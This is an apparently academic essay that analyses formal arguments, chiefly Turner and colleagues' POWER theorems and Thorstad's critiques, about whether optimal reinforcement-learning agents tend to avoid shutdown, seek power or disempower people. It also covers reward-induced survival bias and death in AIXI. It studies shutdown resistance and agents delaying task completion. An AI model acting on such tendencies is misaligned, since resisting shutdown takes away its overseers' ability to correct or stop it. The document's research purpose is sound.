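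This supports Turner and colleagues' reply better than anything in the orbit theorem does, although it concerns catastrophic outcomes in general, not shutdown. It also conflicts with part of Thorstad's case. Thorstad accepts that designers can easily get a reward wrong when writing it as a simple formula, but argues that language models understand instructions well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and its response ruled out infecting people with tumours to speed up the research. But Marklund and colleagues say their results also apply to objectives learned from human feedback or based on a written constitution.

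The two positions are compatible if a system can understand what people want without maximising the reward it was trained on. Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent maximises a fixed objective, while Thorstad's example is about how a model answers questions. A model could give the right answer in conversation and still pursue something else when it acts.

The reply that safe rewards are hard to specify is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from outside the orbit theorem. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly holds that Gallow's work and related criticism leave the safety concern in place but change what the evidence has to show.

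### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

An agent can avoid shutdown without taking control from anyone. Thorstad distinguishes Goal Pursuit from the much stronger claim that agents will pursue some means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters to the stronger claim mainly because people could otherwise switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that an agent would try. The robot that leaves the entrance for the kitchen also avoids shutdown, and the people in the building lose only the power to switch it off.

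The formal definition of POWER does not close this gap, because an agent with much POWER could use it to save the whales. Thorstad adds that an agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it considered shutdown the best outcome. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

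## First point of dispute: how the environment must be shaped

The share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown depends on the environment. In the simplest theorem, a farsighted agent that can end in any of n other terminal states avoids shutdown for n/(n + 1) of reward functions. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind waiting for reward, can freely choose its terminal state, and faces a single off state that it can never leave. We can change these assumptions one at a time and recalculate the share.

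### Delay

Suppose a robot can enter Off on the next step or walk along a corridor of k states, the last of which lets it choose among n endings. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let S be the reward of Off, T₁ to T_k the rewards in the corridor and M the reward of the best ending. If we multiply both totals by (1 − γ)/γ, which doesn't change their order, Off is worth S and the corridor is worth

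(1 − γ)(T₁ + γT₂ + … + γ^(k−1) T_k) + γ^k M.

This is a weighted average of rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning as in the candy game, the corridor beats Off with a probability equal to the average value of the expression. Each T averages 1/2 and M averages n/(n + 1), so the probability is

(1 − γ^k)/2 + γ^k × n/(n + 1).

With k = 1 and n = 2, this equals (3 + γ)/6, the value found for that game. The table gives the share of reward functions that favour the corridor when it leads to ten endings.

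| Length of corridor | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 86.8% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 10 steps | 64.3% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| 100 steps | 50.0% | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 50.0% | 50.0% | 65.0% |

The formula can also be written as 1/2 + γ^k × (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)), so delay shrinks the whole advantage by the factor γ^k. Extra endings cannot make up for this. With a ten-step corridor and γ = 0.9, even an unlimited number of endings would raise the share only from 64 to 67 per cent.

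At γ = 0 the tendency disappears. The robot compares only the next state on each side, so it prefers each side half the time. If the entrance had three doors as well as the off switch, a robot with γ = 0 would avoid Off three times out of four, but only because of the number of doors, regardless of what lies behind them.

Turner and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, the best action can change with the discount rate only if the agent may have to give up a reward now for a larger one later. If Off and ten other endings are all one step away, the robot goes straight to the best of the eleven at any discount rate, and avoids Off for 10/11 of reward functions.

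Turner and colleagues also prove that delay reduces POWER. If an agent must take ℓ steps without a choice, its POWER is (1 − γ^ℓ) times the average reward plus γ^ℓ times the POWER it has when the wait ends. For uniform rewards, this is the same as the earlier corridor formula.

Fleeing down the corridor is at a disadvantage because Off is immediate. Suppose instead that the operator needs k steps to reach the switch and the robot needs k steps to get away. The robot's possible paths after fleeing then include a copy of the path that ends in Off, with the same timing. The stricter symmetry theorem therefore applies, and most reward functions favour fleeing at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, provided there are at least two endings to flee to.

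### When the dead end is favoured

With uniformly distributed rewards, delay can remove the robot's preference for the corridor but never reverse it. Other distributions can reverse it, as a counterexample by Turner and colleagues shows. An agent at a crossroads can go to a glade, where it stays forever, or to an oasis. The oasis leads to a rock, and from the rock the agent can go to the mountains or a house and stay there. The oasis has more POWER than the glade because an agent at the oasis can still choose where to end up.

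The rewards are i.i.d., and the probability that a reward is at most x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. At γ = 0.12, Turner and colleagues report that the glade is optimal for about 91 per cent of reward functions. This figure is too high. The glade is optimal when its reward is at least

0.88 × oasis + 0.1056 × rock + 0.0144 × the better of mountains and house.

Call this sum Y. A single reward is at least y with probability 1 − y², so the share of reward functions for which the glade is optimal is 1 minus the average of Y². Y has a mean of about 0.669 and a variance of about 0.044, so the average of Y² is about 0.491 and the glade's share is about 51 per cent.

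The counterexample still works, because it needs only a majority, but the glade's share never exceeds about 51.2 per cent at any discount rate γ. The share falls below half when γ is above about 0.43, and it approaches one third, the share expected from counting the endings, as γ approaches 1.

The glade has a small advantage because the reward distribution is skewed, with a median of about 0.71 and a mean of 0.67. The glade's reward is a single draw, which beats the mean more than half the time, while the path through the oasis earns an average of several rewards, which tends to lie near the mean. A longer path strengthens the effect. In a corridor so long that its endings no longer matter, Off is optimal for about 55 per cent of reward functions at γ = 0.9. If the distribution were reversed, making low rewards the common ones, Off would be optimal for only about 45 per cent.

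The robot's options are identical in these two cases, so the layout of the environment does not determine which side is favoured. Turner and colleagues prove that, even with i.i.d. rewards, no rule based only on the layout can always identify the action that is more often optimal. This limit on their theory does not apply to the rule for endings, because that rule holds as γ approaches 1 and compares single states with each other.

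### Chance instead of choice

Suppose the robot can enter Off or stay on, but if it stays on, a coin toss sends it to one of two terminal states. The robot can't choose between those two states, so it compares the reward for Off with the average of their rewards. Each option is better half the time if the reward distribution is symmetric, but a lopsided distribution can favour either one, as in the earlier case of a robot that can only alternate between two rooms.

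Shuffling a fixed set of rewards gives no general advantage either. If one of the three states has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0, Off has the 1 in one shuffle out of three. In the other two, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and beats Off. If two states have a reward of 1 and one has 0, Off has a 1 in two shuffles out of three and beats the coin toss, which is worth 0.5. So shuffling favours survival when good outcomes are rare and shutdown when bad outcomes are rare.

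Between full control and none, the tendency grows steadily. Suppose the robot aims at one of n endings and reaches it with probability q. Otherwise it lands in one of the n at random. With uniform rewards and no delay, staying on is optimal with probability

1/2 + q × (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)).

The control probability q has the same effect here as γ^k had in the corridor. With ten endings, the share is 91 per cent under full control, 70 per cent at q = 0.5 and 50 per cent at q = 0. When there is both a delay and a lack of control, the two factors multiply, so with q = 0.5 and a ten-step corridor at γ = 0.99, the share is 68.5 per cent.

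The number of states the robot visits does not measure its control. A robot that survives but must cycle through ten rooms in a fixed order forever has only one possible future, just as it does in Off. Turner and colleagues reject reachability as a measure of power because it does not distinguish an agent that passes through a state from one that can choose to stay there.

Chance also makes the symmetry theorems harder to apply, because relabelling states can move a probability from one state to another but cannot change its size. Relabelling can turn one 50–50 gamble into another, for example, but not into a 51–49 gamble. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can break the symmetry their theorems require.

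When the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, but the tendency may still exist. Suppose going left leads to a gamble with 50/50 odds, while going right offers a choice of ten gambles with 51/49 odds, and no two gambles share an ending. The condition fails because no relabelling of the endings turns the left gamble into one of those on the right. Yet with i.i.d. rewards, going right is still optimal for close to ten out of eleven reward functions, because the difference in odds is so small.

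One reliable alternative to shutdown, such as the kitchen, is enough to restore the swap argument's guarantee, however irregular the robot's other options are. To rule out this guarantee, a designer would have to make every alternative unreliable.

### Counting the off states

In the terminal-state theorem, shutdown counts as one ending because the model contains one off state. Suppose the modeller divides it into k states that the robot can choose between, such as being off in the hall or off in the garage. If all the rewards are i.i.d. and there are n other endings, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + k). With ten other endings, that share is 91 per cent for one off state, 50 per cent for ten and 9 per cent for a hundred.

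Dividing Off into several states makes shutdown more attractive only if the robot can choose among them. If chance decides among ten off states, shutdown is worth the average of their ten rewards, which is rarely very high. The best of the ten other endings is then worth more than shutdown for over 99 per cent of reward functions, so dividing Off makes shutdown less attractive.

A modeller can divide the other endings too. Suppose the model also records which of 100 positions a chair is in, and the robot can move the chair before the robot settles in any ending, including Off. Each of the eleven endings becomes 100 endings, and the share stays at 10/11. If the model records the chair's position only while the robot is running, there are 1,000 endings with the robot running and one with it off, so the share rises to 99.9 per cent even though the robot and the chair are the same as before.

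A count is therefore informative only if it describes the world in the same detail for shutdown as for staying on. The count for shutdown should also include whatever the robot can still arrange before it enters Off, such as the building's use in the earlier example.

### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on the dependence on state counts. The example keeps the environment with a left room and a right room, but replaces Off with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent cannot leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. The states stand for harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep.

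A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. In this small environment, three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them. The agent enters the first state as it would enter the right room, and can then settle in either of the other two or alternate between them. The timing also matches, so the stricter symmetry theorem applies, and most reward functions favour Dreamland over either room at any discount rate.

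If the same change is made in the building from the first section, so that a Dreamland of 97 states replaces Off, Dreamland contains 97 of the 100 places where the robot can settle. With i.i.d. rewards, a farsighted robot then enters Dreamland for 97 per cent of reward functions, up from 25 per cent for the single off state.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. Designers could then easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland, because even an agent that refused to be switched off would go there and count sheep.

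Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them about equally. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this answer, but thinks it abandons the method of counting. If a large network makes no more difference to the agent than a single off state, the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of how likely the agent is to accept it.

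The first option has two drawbacks for designers. An agent that goes to Dreamland at once is as useless as one that switches itself off at once. Dreamland also has to run on some machine, and its states are inescapable only if nobody can switch that machine off. If people can, Dreamland leads to an ordinary off state unless the agent prevents it. The counting argument for agents entering Dreamland would then also imply that they tend to secure the machine first.

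The second option weakens the theorems more. Suppose the 97 states always share one reward. Dreamland then counts as one ending among four, and the robot enters it for 25 per cent of reward functions, the same share for which it would enter Off. This result is sensible, but it required us to decide which states an agent would treat as alike. We would have to decide this for the endings outside Dreamland too. If the kitchen, the library and the garden also shared one reward, the robot would enter Dreamland for half of reward functions.

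Shuffling makes the problem worse. A reward function that gives the kitchen 1 and every other state 0.5 sends the robot to the kitchen. Of the shuffles that put the 1 on a place where the robot can settle, 97 out of 100 put it in Dreamland. Each of those shuffles makes one sheep-counting state better than all the others, although the original reward function treated them alike. Shuffling therefore does not preserve the similarity between states that the second option relies on.

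Defenders of the structural view can still choose the second option if they have an independent reason to think that life outside offers more real variety than Dreamland. One such reason is that most tasks concern the outside world, where counting sheep changes nothing. But that is a claim about which goals are likely, and it does not follow from the layout of the environment.

### Who decides what counts as a state

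Turner and a critic debated this problem in a long forum exchange. The critic began with an imaginary chatbot that writes a message at each step. The message appears in the world without any computer there running the chatbot, so nobody can switch it off. The critic argued that if the chatbot's reward depends on payments from a customer, its best message might manipulate the customer, take over other computers and stop people from interfering.

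Turner replied that this was an argument about one reward function. Nothing that happens in the world can expand or reduce the chatbot's later choice of messages, so the same number of sequences remain open whatever it writes first. If each sequence leads to a different state and the rewards are i.i.d., each of a thousand possible messages is the best first message for one reward function in a thousand.

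The critic pointed out that someone at a bank might notice and stop the payments. That could give this chatbot a reason to protect the payments, but it would not threaten the chatbot, which could go on writing. The structural argument predicts no tendency towards self-preservation in an environment where nothing can switch an agent off or limit its choices, even if particular goals lead to harmful behaviour.

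The critic then extended the argument to any environment by adding a log of all past actions to the description of each state. The log has no effect on events, but states that used to be the same now differ if the agent reached them through different actions. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the states form a tree that branches equally everywhere, so with i.i.d. rewards every state has the same POWER. The critic found it absurd that adding a log that affects nothing could make instrumental convergence disappear.

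A small example shows how much depends on the log. A robot's first command is either to wait, which leads to Off, or to go on, which lets it reach the kitchen or the library. Ten more commands follow, each with two options, and the robot then stays in its final state forever. The robot is farsighted, and the rewards of its final states are i.i.d.

| What distinguishes one final state from another | Final states after waiting | Final states after going on | Share that favours going on |
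|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the robot is | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| A log of every command, including those sent to a robot that is off | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |
| A log of commands only while the robot is running | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

The physical events are the same in all three rows. The critic's equal tree corresponds to the second row, and the critic accepted that the argument fails if the agent reaches a point where it can no longer influence the environment. Whether shutdown is such a point depends on what the log records. If the log stops when the robot does, as in the third row, it strengthens the tendency instead of removing it.

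Turner agreed that the tendency disappears from the equal tree if every logged state gets its own independent reward. But this changes the original assumption about goals. If we draw rewards for the original states and then add a log, all the logged versions of the kitchen keep the same reward, so the agent's choices and the share of rewards that favour avoiding shutdown do not change. Rewards for whole histories of actions are a much larger class, and most of them give the agent no reason to favour any particular action.

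Both sides have a point. The log does not change what an agent with a given goal will do, so it cannot create or remove a real danger. But it changes which set of goals the phrase "i.i.d. over states" refers to, so whoever chooses the states also chooses which differences in the world a random goal can depend on.

Turner and colleagues suggest arguing that no reasonable description of a task would make it common for farsighted agents to allow shutdown, which avoids having to defend one particular description. This is a good standard, but "reasonable" must be defined to exclude both Dreamland and the equal tree. The standard is easiest to meet when the alternatives to shutdown differ in ways that matter to the people who set the task, and when the agent loses its influence over them when switched off.

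### Being trapped now and being trapped later

Thorstad summarises the structural result too broadly, as a tendency to avoid 1-cycles because they close off options. In the building, every farsighted robot ends up in a 1-cycle, since there is nowhere else to settle. Turner and colleagues claim only that agents tend not to settle in any particular 1-cycle named in advance. An agent may still pass through that 1-cycle or wait there for a while.

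A building with a lobby shows the difference between waiting and being trapped. A robot can stay in the lobby indefinitely or enter one of four rooms, each with a door that locks behind it. Staying keeps all five places available, so the lobby has the most POWER. Yet with i.i.d. rewards, the lobby is the best of the five places for only one reward function in five. In the other four cases, a farsighted robot gives up its options to enter the room with the highest reward. Turner and colleagues compare such an agent to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it.

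The robot can leave the lobby but not an off state, and it cannot leave any of the four rooms either. The count therefore gives the robot as much reason to avoid being locked in the wrong room while fully operational as to avoid being switched off, and no reason specific to survival.

A farsighted robot would lose less from shutdown if it were temporary. Suppose Off gives S per step until an operator restarts the robot, which happens with probability 1/10 at each step, and the robot then goes to its best ending, worth M per step. At any γ below 1, going directly to that ending is better than switching off first whenever M is greater than S, so with n endings the share of reward functions that favours staying on is still n/(n + 1). But at γ = 0.99, the robot loses only about 9 per cent of the difference between M and S by switching off first. An average-optimal robot loses nothing, because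 a pause does not affect its long-run reward per step.

The reverse case is a robot that cannot live forever. Suppose it stays in its best ending until it breaks down, with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step, and then remains in Off permanently. An average-optimal robot is indifferent about when to switch off, because it ends up in Off whatever it does. A robot that discounts future reward, at any γ below 1, still prefers its best ending to immediate shutdown whenever M is greater than S.

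As γ approaches 1, the total gain from carrying on approaches 1,000 times the difference between M and S, because the robot lasts 1,000 steps on average. Since this gain is finite, a long, unrewarding detour can lose more reward than it gains, even when γ is very close to 1. In the original theorem, the benefit of a better ending eventually outweighed any finite delay.

An agent can also resist shutdown today and choose it later. For example, suppose a machine must shut down on one of 100 days, each of which leaves the world in a different final state, and the rewards for these states are i.i.d. A farsighted machine picks the day with the best final state, so it refuses to shut down on the first day for 99 per cent of reward functions. Yet it is certain to be off by day 100, and on average it shuts down after about 50 days.

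The earlier result for Pac-Man works in the same way, because many of the endings that survival keeps available are later deaths.

The delay may be the operator's whole problem. An operator who finds a dangerous fault on the first day gains little from knowing that the machine would shut itself down on day 60.

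## Second point of dispute: which reward functions are counted

Two people can agree on every detail of an environment and still disagree about how often agents in it would avoid shutdown, because they are counting different sets of reward functions. One may count only functions where reward depends on where the agent ends up, while the other counts functions where reward can depend on everything the agent sees and does along the way.

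### States, observations and actions

Turner illustrated this with an agent that watches a four-pixel black-and-white image through a webcam. At each of 50 steps, the agent flips one pixel. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the image.

In the first case, reward depends on the state, which consists of the image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state forever and maximises average reward, so only that state's reward matters. Death leads to one final state, while Turner counts 16 for a living agent, one for each pattern of four pixels. By the earlier swap argument, at least 16 out of 17 shuffles favour survival.

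That count is slightly too high. The agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, so after 50 flips from a blank image the number of lit pixels is always even. Only 8 of the 16 patterns qualify, which lowers the guaranteed share to 8 out of 9. The original figure would be right if the agent could also leave the image unchanged.

Now suppose the agent's goal is a utility function that gives a value to each complete sequence of images. Death still leads to a single sequence. An agent that starts by flipping the second pixel has 49 choices left, each with four options, so it can produce 4⁴⁹ sequences, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Any of these can swap values with the death sequence. The share of shuffles that favour flipping the first pixel over the second is therefore at most about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, this upper limit is 1 in 10¹⁹⁶.

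In the final case, utility depends on the agent's actions as well as the images. A dead agent can still choose which pixel to try to flip, and the utility function can value these choices even though they have no effect. There are 4⁴⁹ histories after either first move. Exchanging the two sets of histories turns every utility function that favours the first pixel into one that favours the second, and vice versa, so the two moves are favoured equally often.

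| What the agent's goal can depend on | Possibilities after flipping pixel 1 (death) | Possibilities after flipping pixel 2 | Share of shuffles that favour pixel 2 over pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 by Turner's count, 8 in fact | At least 94%, or 89% |
| The sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The images and the actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 50% |

With independent random values in the last row, the agent still survives three times out of four, but only because three of its four possible first moves are harmless.

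The differences depend on which histories must have the same value. If utility doesn't depend on actions, all 4⁴⁹ histories after death must have the same value, because they differ only in their actions. Histories after survival can still have different values because they pass through different states, and this creates the tendency to survive. If utility depends only on the final state, histories that end in the same living state must also have the same value, which weakens the tendency.

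Ignoring actions also rules out the exchange that made the odds even. Suppose each first move leads to only two histories, and a utility function gives 5 to both death histories and 2 and 1 to the living ones. Exchanging the two sides would give the death histories the values 2 and 1. But they consist of the same images, so a utility function over images must give them the same value. Swapping the value of the single death sequence with that of a living sequence is still allowed, and those swaps all favour survival.

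The even odds hold in deterministic environments, but when the environment is random, the result depends on the kind of randomness. As with the command log in the earlier example, letting goals depend on actions adds many goals to the count without changing what any particular agent does.

Turner defends the structural view by arguing that these extra goals are unlike those people give to machines. Any sequence of actions can easily be rewarded directly, by giving 1 to histories that begin with it and 0 to the rest, but it is much harder to find a reward over Pac-Man's states that makes a farsighted player begin by circling the maze anticlockwise. This is a good reason to doubt both the even odds and the 3 × 10²⁹ figure, because a random utility function over image sequences can assign very different values to two sequences that differ only in one pixel on step 17, and few designers would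 want that either.

### Rewards built from features

Designers usually reward a few features, such as the dots Pac-Man has eaten or whether a robot hand has solved a Rubik's cube. Shuffling these rewards among the states usually produces a reward function that follows no simple rule. If each of a million states has a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2^1,000,000 possible reward functions but fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of at most 1,000 bits, so almost none of the functions can be described that briefly.

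Turner uses a small grid to show what happens when reward depends on features. The agent can go left or right. The left side has two places to stay, one with a triangle and one unmarked. The right side has three, one with a circle, one with a star, and one unmarked.

If each place has its own i.i.d. reward, the best of the five is on the right 3/5 of the time. The state-level theorem guarantees only 1/2, because it needs a whole-number ratio. Suppose instead that reward depends only on shape, with a weight for each shape and 0 for an unmarked place. The unmarked places then give the agent no reason to prefer either side, which leaves one shape on the left and two on the right. Going right is optimal for at least 2/3 of the ways to shuffle the weights.

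This figure includes ties. If all three weights are negative, the agent does best in an unmarked place, which it can find on either side. This happens 1/8 of the time if each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative. If the weights are also continuous and drawn from the same distribution, going right is strictly better 58 per cent of the time and going left 29 per cent.

The result for states also holds for features when swapping two states changes the features in the same way as swapping the features directly. In the grid, swapping the triangle's place with the circle's place and then looking at the shape gives the same answer as looking at the shape and then swapping "triangle" with "circle".

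A grid with signed coordinates fails this test. Reward is now *ax* + *by*, where *x* and *y* are the agent's coordinates and *a* and *b* are the weights. On the left, the agent can stay at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and on the right at (1, 0) or (1, 1). Exchanging the labels *x* and *y* can't turn −1 into 1, so the theorem does not apply, even though the two sides look like mirror images.

The best place on the right is worth *a* + *b* if *b* is positive, and *a* otherwise. It is better than the best place on the left exactly when 2*a* + *b* is above zero. Whichever way the two weights are ordered, the agent goes right if both are positive, and left if both are negative or if they are 1 and −3. Which side is favoured therefore depends on which signs are plausible for the weights, because shuffling the weights does not change their signs.

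Defining reward over features can also remove a tendency that was very strong when reward was defined over states. Suppose reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, with one weight for each. Swapping the weights reverses the agent's preference, so staying alive and dying are equally likely to be optimal, even if a thousand states count as alive and only one as dead.

More realistic features often favour survival without any shuffling. Turner considers an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a capable agent gathers that resource and avoids being wiped out. If all the weights are negative, it gets rid of its resources and then has no reason to care whether it loses.

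The negative case depends on the game, however, because an agent whose goal is to own nothing may still need to survive long enough to get rid of what it has. In a discussion of the example, a commenter pointed out that an agent with a large starting stock might have to build more facilities to spend it quickly, and might attack an opponent who could interfere with the spending. Turner agreed that this would happen in some games, but not in ordinary StarCraft II, where players start with few resources.

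### Plausible shuffles

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem includes a closure condition to deal with implausible rewards. They start with a set of permitted reward functions and count only the part of each orbit that lies inside it. The theorem guarantees a ratio of *n* to 1 for avoiding shutdown only if every permitted reward function that favours shutdown has *n* different shuffled versions that favour avoiding it and are also permitted.

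Suppose a designer of the robot in the building would always give a reward of 1 to one place and 0 to all others. If Off, the kitchen, the library and the garden are all plausible choices, the ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of avoiding shutdown. If only Off and the kitchen are plausible, the ratio is 1 to 1. If Off is the only plausible choice, the shuffled versions are not permitted, so the theorem does not apply, and the robot always shuts down.

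The condition applies only to reward functions that favour shutdown, which need plausible shuffles. A designer who wants useful work might reward the kitchen, the library or the garden but never Off. No plausible reward function then favours shutdown, so the condition is met automatically and the robot always avoids shutdown. Excluding implausible reward functions can therefore strengthen the tendency to avoid shutdown as well as weaken it.

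In the example of helping an old lady across the street, Thorstad effectively denies that closure holds, because he treats the shuffled values as ones he could not easily have had. Turner expects closure to hold in the cases that matter, because the methods people use to specify objectives can express a wide range of objectives. But a method that can express a reward function may still be very unlikely to produce it, whereas the theorem gives every permitted member of an orbit equal weight.

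One way to assign unequal weights is to treat simpler reward functions as more likely, halving a function's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. We can describe a shuffled reward function by giving the original and specifying which swap to make. Specifying one of *n* swaps takes about log₂ *n* bits, which makes each shuffled version about *n* times less likely than the original. Together, the *n* shuffled versions are therefore only about as likely as the original.

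The description also needs K bits to explain how to find the swaps, which may require describing the whole environment. The earlier upper limit on the probability that shutdown is strictly best was 1/(1 + *nc*). Here *c* is 2⁻ᴷ/*n*, so the limit becomes 1/(1 + 2⁻ᴷ). Even if K is only 10, the limit is 99.9 per cent, which rules out almost nothing.

Simple reward functions do not necessarily favour shutdown. A shuffled version may have a much shorter description of its own. For example, "reward the kitchen" is about as short as "reward Off". To find out which side a preference for simplicity favours, we would have to compare the simple goals on each side, because we can't work it out from the number of possible swaps.

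### When being off is worth zero

In the terminal-state theorems, the reward for Off can be the highest or the lowest of all. Reinforcement-learning researchers often fix it at zero instead. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that we can treat an agent whose task has ended as entering a terminal state with zero reward, so the total reward is what the agent collected before the end.

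Suppose a farsighted agent can enter Off, with a reward of zero forever, or settle in any of *n* other endings. Each of the others independently has a positive reward with probability *p* and a negative one otherwise. Shutdown is best only if all *n* rewards are negative, so its probability is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Shutdown is never best if every reward is positive and always best if every reward is negative. The table compares this with the i.i.d. count, in which the reward for Off is drawn from the same distribution as the rewards for the other endings.

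| How Off gets its reward | 3 other endings | 10 other endings | 100 other endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, others never positive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero, others positive 1% of the time | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| Zero, others positive 10% of the time | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| Zero, others positive half the time | 12.5% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Zero, others always positive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drawn from the same distribution as the others | 25% | 9% | 1% |

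The earlier i.i.d. calculation averaged F(x)ⁿ over every reward x that Off might have. The zero convention fixes x at 0, where F(0), the chance that another ending is no better than Off, is 1 − *p*, so the formula becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten other endings, the two methods agree when *p* is about 21 per cent. The zero convention makes shutdown more common than the i.i.d. calculation does when *p* is lower than this, and less common when *p* is higher.

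The convention also breaks the swap argument. Suppose the other endings have rewards of −1, −2 and −3. Shutdown is best under all six ways of shuffling these rewards while Off stays at zero. The swaps that would make another ending better than shutdown give Off a negative reward, which the convention forbids, so closure fails. The convention also conflicts with Tarsney's assumption that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, because Off's value can no longer be swapped.

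Independence matters as much here as before, because designers often give all the rewards the same sign, for instance with a small penalty for every step or a bonus for staying upright. If the endings all have positive rewards with probability *p* and all have negative rewards otherwise, shutdown is best with probability 1 − *p*, however many endings there are.

When every reward outside Off has the same sign, the result holds even if the agent is not farsighted. Each further step raises the total if rewards are positive and lowers it if they are negative. So at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, an agent with only negative rewards should shut down as soon as it can, and one with only positive rewards should never choose certain, immediate shutdown over carrying on.

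Many practical reward functions combine penalties with positive rewards. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 for each step and gains 10 on delivery, after which the task ends and it receives nothing more. Without discounting, a robot six steps from its destination can still earn a total of 4, so it should refuse to be switched off. A robot 15 steps away would finish with −5, so it should accept. Whether this reward function favours staying on therefore depends on how much of the journey is left.

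The zero point matters because adding a constant to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but adding it to every reward except Off's can change it. If the robot in the building gets 0 in Off and −0.2, −0.5 or −0.9 elsewhere, it should shut down. Adding 1 to all four rewards doesn't change that. But if Off stays at 0 and the others rise to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the robot should go to the room worth 0.8.

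This causes practical problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's example. In the method that Kostrikov and colleagues examine, a network estimates the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward for actions that look more like the expert's. One common formula makes this reward always positive and another makes it always negative, but the end of the task is worth zero under both.

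In their three-state example, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the task. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns about 1.06, even if the step back gives no reward. The formula therefore rewards the agent for delaying the end of the task, although the expert finished as quickly as possible.

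*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "survival bias" and calls the opposite problem, which occurs with negative rewards, "termination bias". *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests for these biases. In each, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so an algorithm that tends to stop early regardless of reward does badly in the first and well in the second.

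Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the terminal state from the expert's behaviour instead of assuming it is zero. Off then has its own value again, as in the terminal-state theorems, but the value comes from evidence about what the expert was trying to do.

### Death in universal agents

The value of zero is not a designer's convention in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. At each step, it predicts its next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities it assigns to all possible percepts can sum to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses to model the world may stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance.

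In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that assigning this probability to a permanent state with zero reward would not change the value of any policy. AIXI therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though no one specified that value.

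An agent that knows its true environment and has at least one action with a non-zero value will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative. If its rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

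The theorem about positive rewards covers only certain death, so an agent whose rewards are all positive may still take large risks. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky action gives 2, but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. Rewards are discounted by half at each step, starting with the first. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, compared with 2/3 for always choosing the risky one, so the agent chooses the safe action. But if the risky action gave a reward of 4, always choosing it would have a value of 4/3, and the agent would choose it every time. Its chance of surviving ten steps would then be less than 1 in 1,000.

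AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can learn only while it is alive. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses. In one, each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death. In the other, the world is the same except that it is safe. After surviving 20 steps, AIXI gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only about 11 per cent, because survival was more likely in the safe world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the course it takes falls to zero in the long run, even if the true risk does not. An agent that values survival can therefore become careless about familiar dangers, though it may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

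Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Its designers would not have to specify a forbidden level of ability. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and would need a safe way to destroy itself. The proposal relies on death being permanent. If people could restart the agent, it would have a reason to stop them.

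Researchers still use this interpretation of death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives rewards after the agent's death no weight in the value of its policy. Wyeth and Hutter question this interpretation. They extend AIXI to utility functions over whole histories, including those that stop early, so a designer can choose the value of an early death instead of accepting zero. They also know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an actual chance of death, and suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what happens next.

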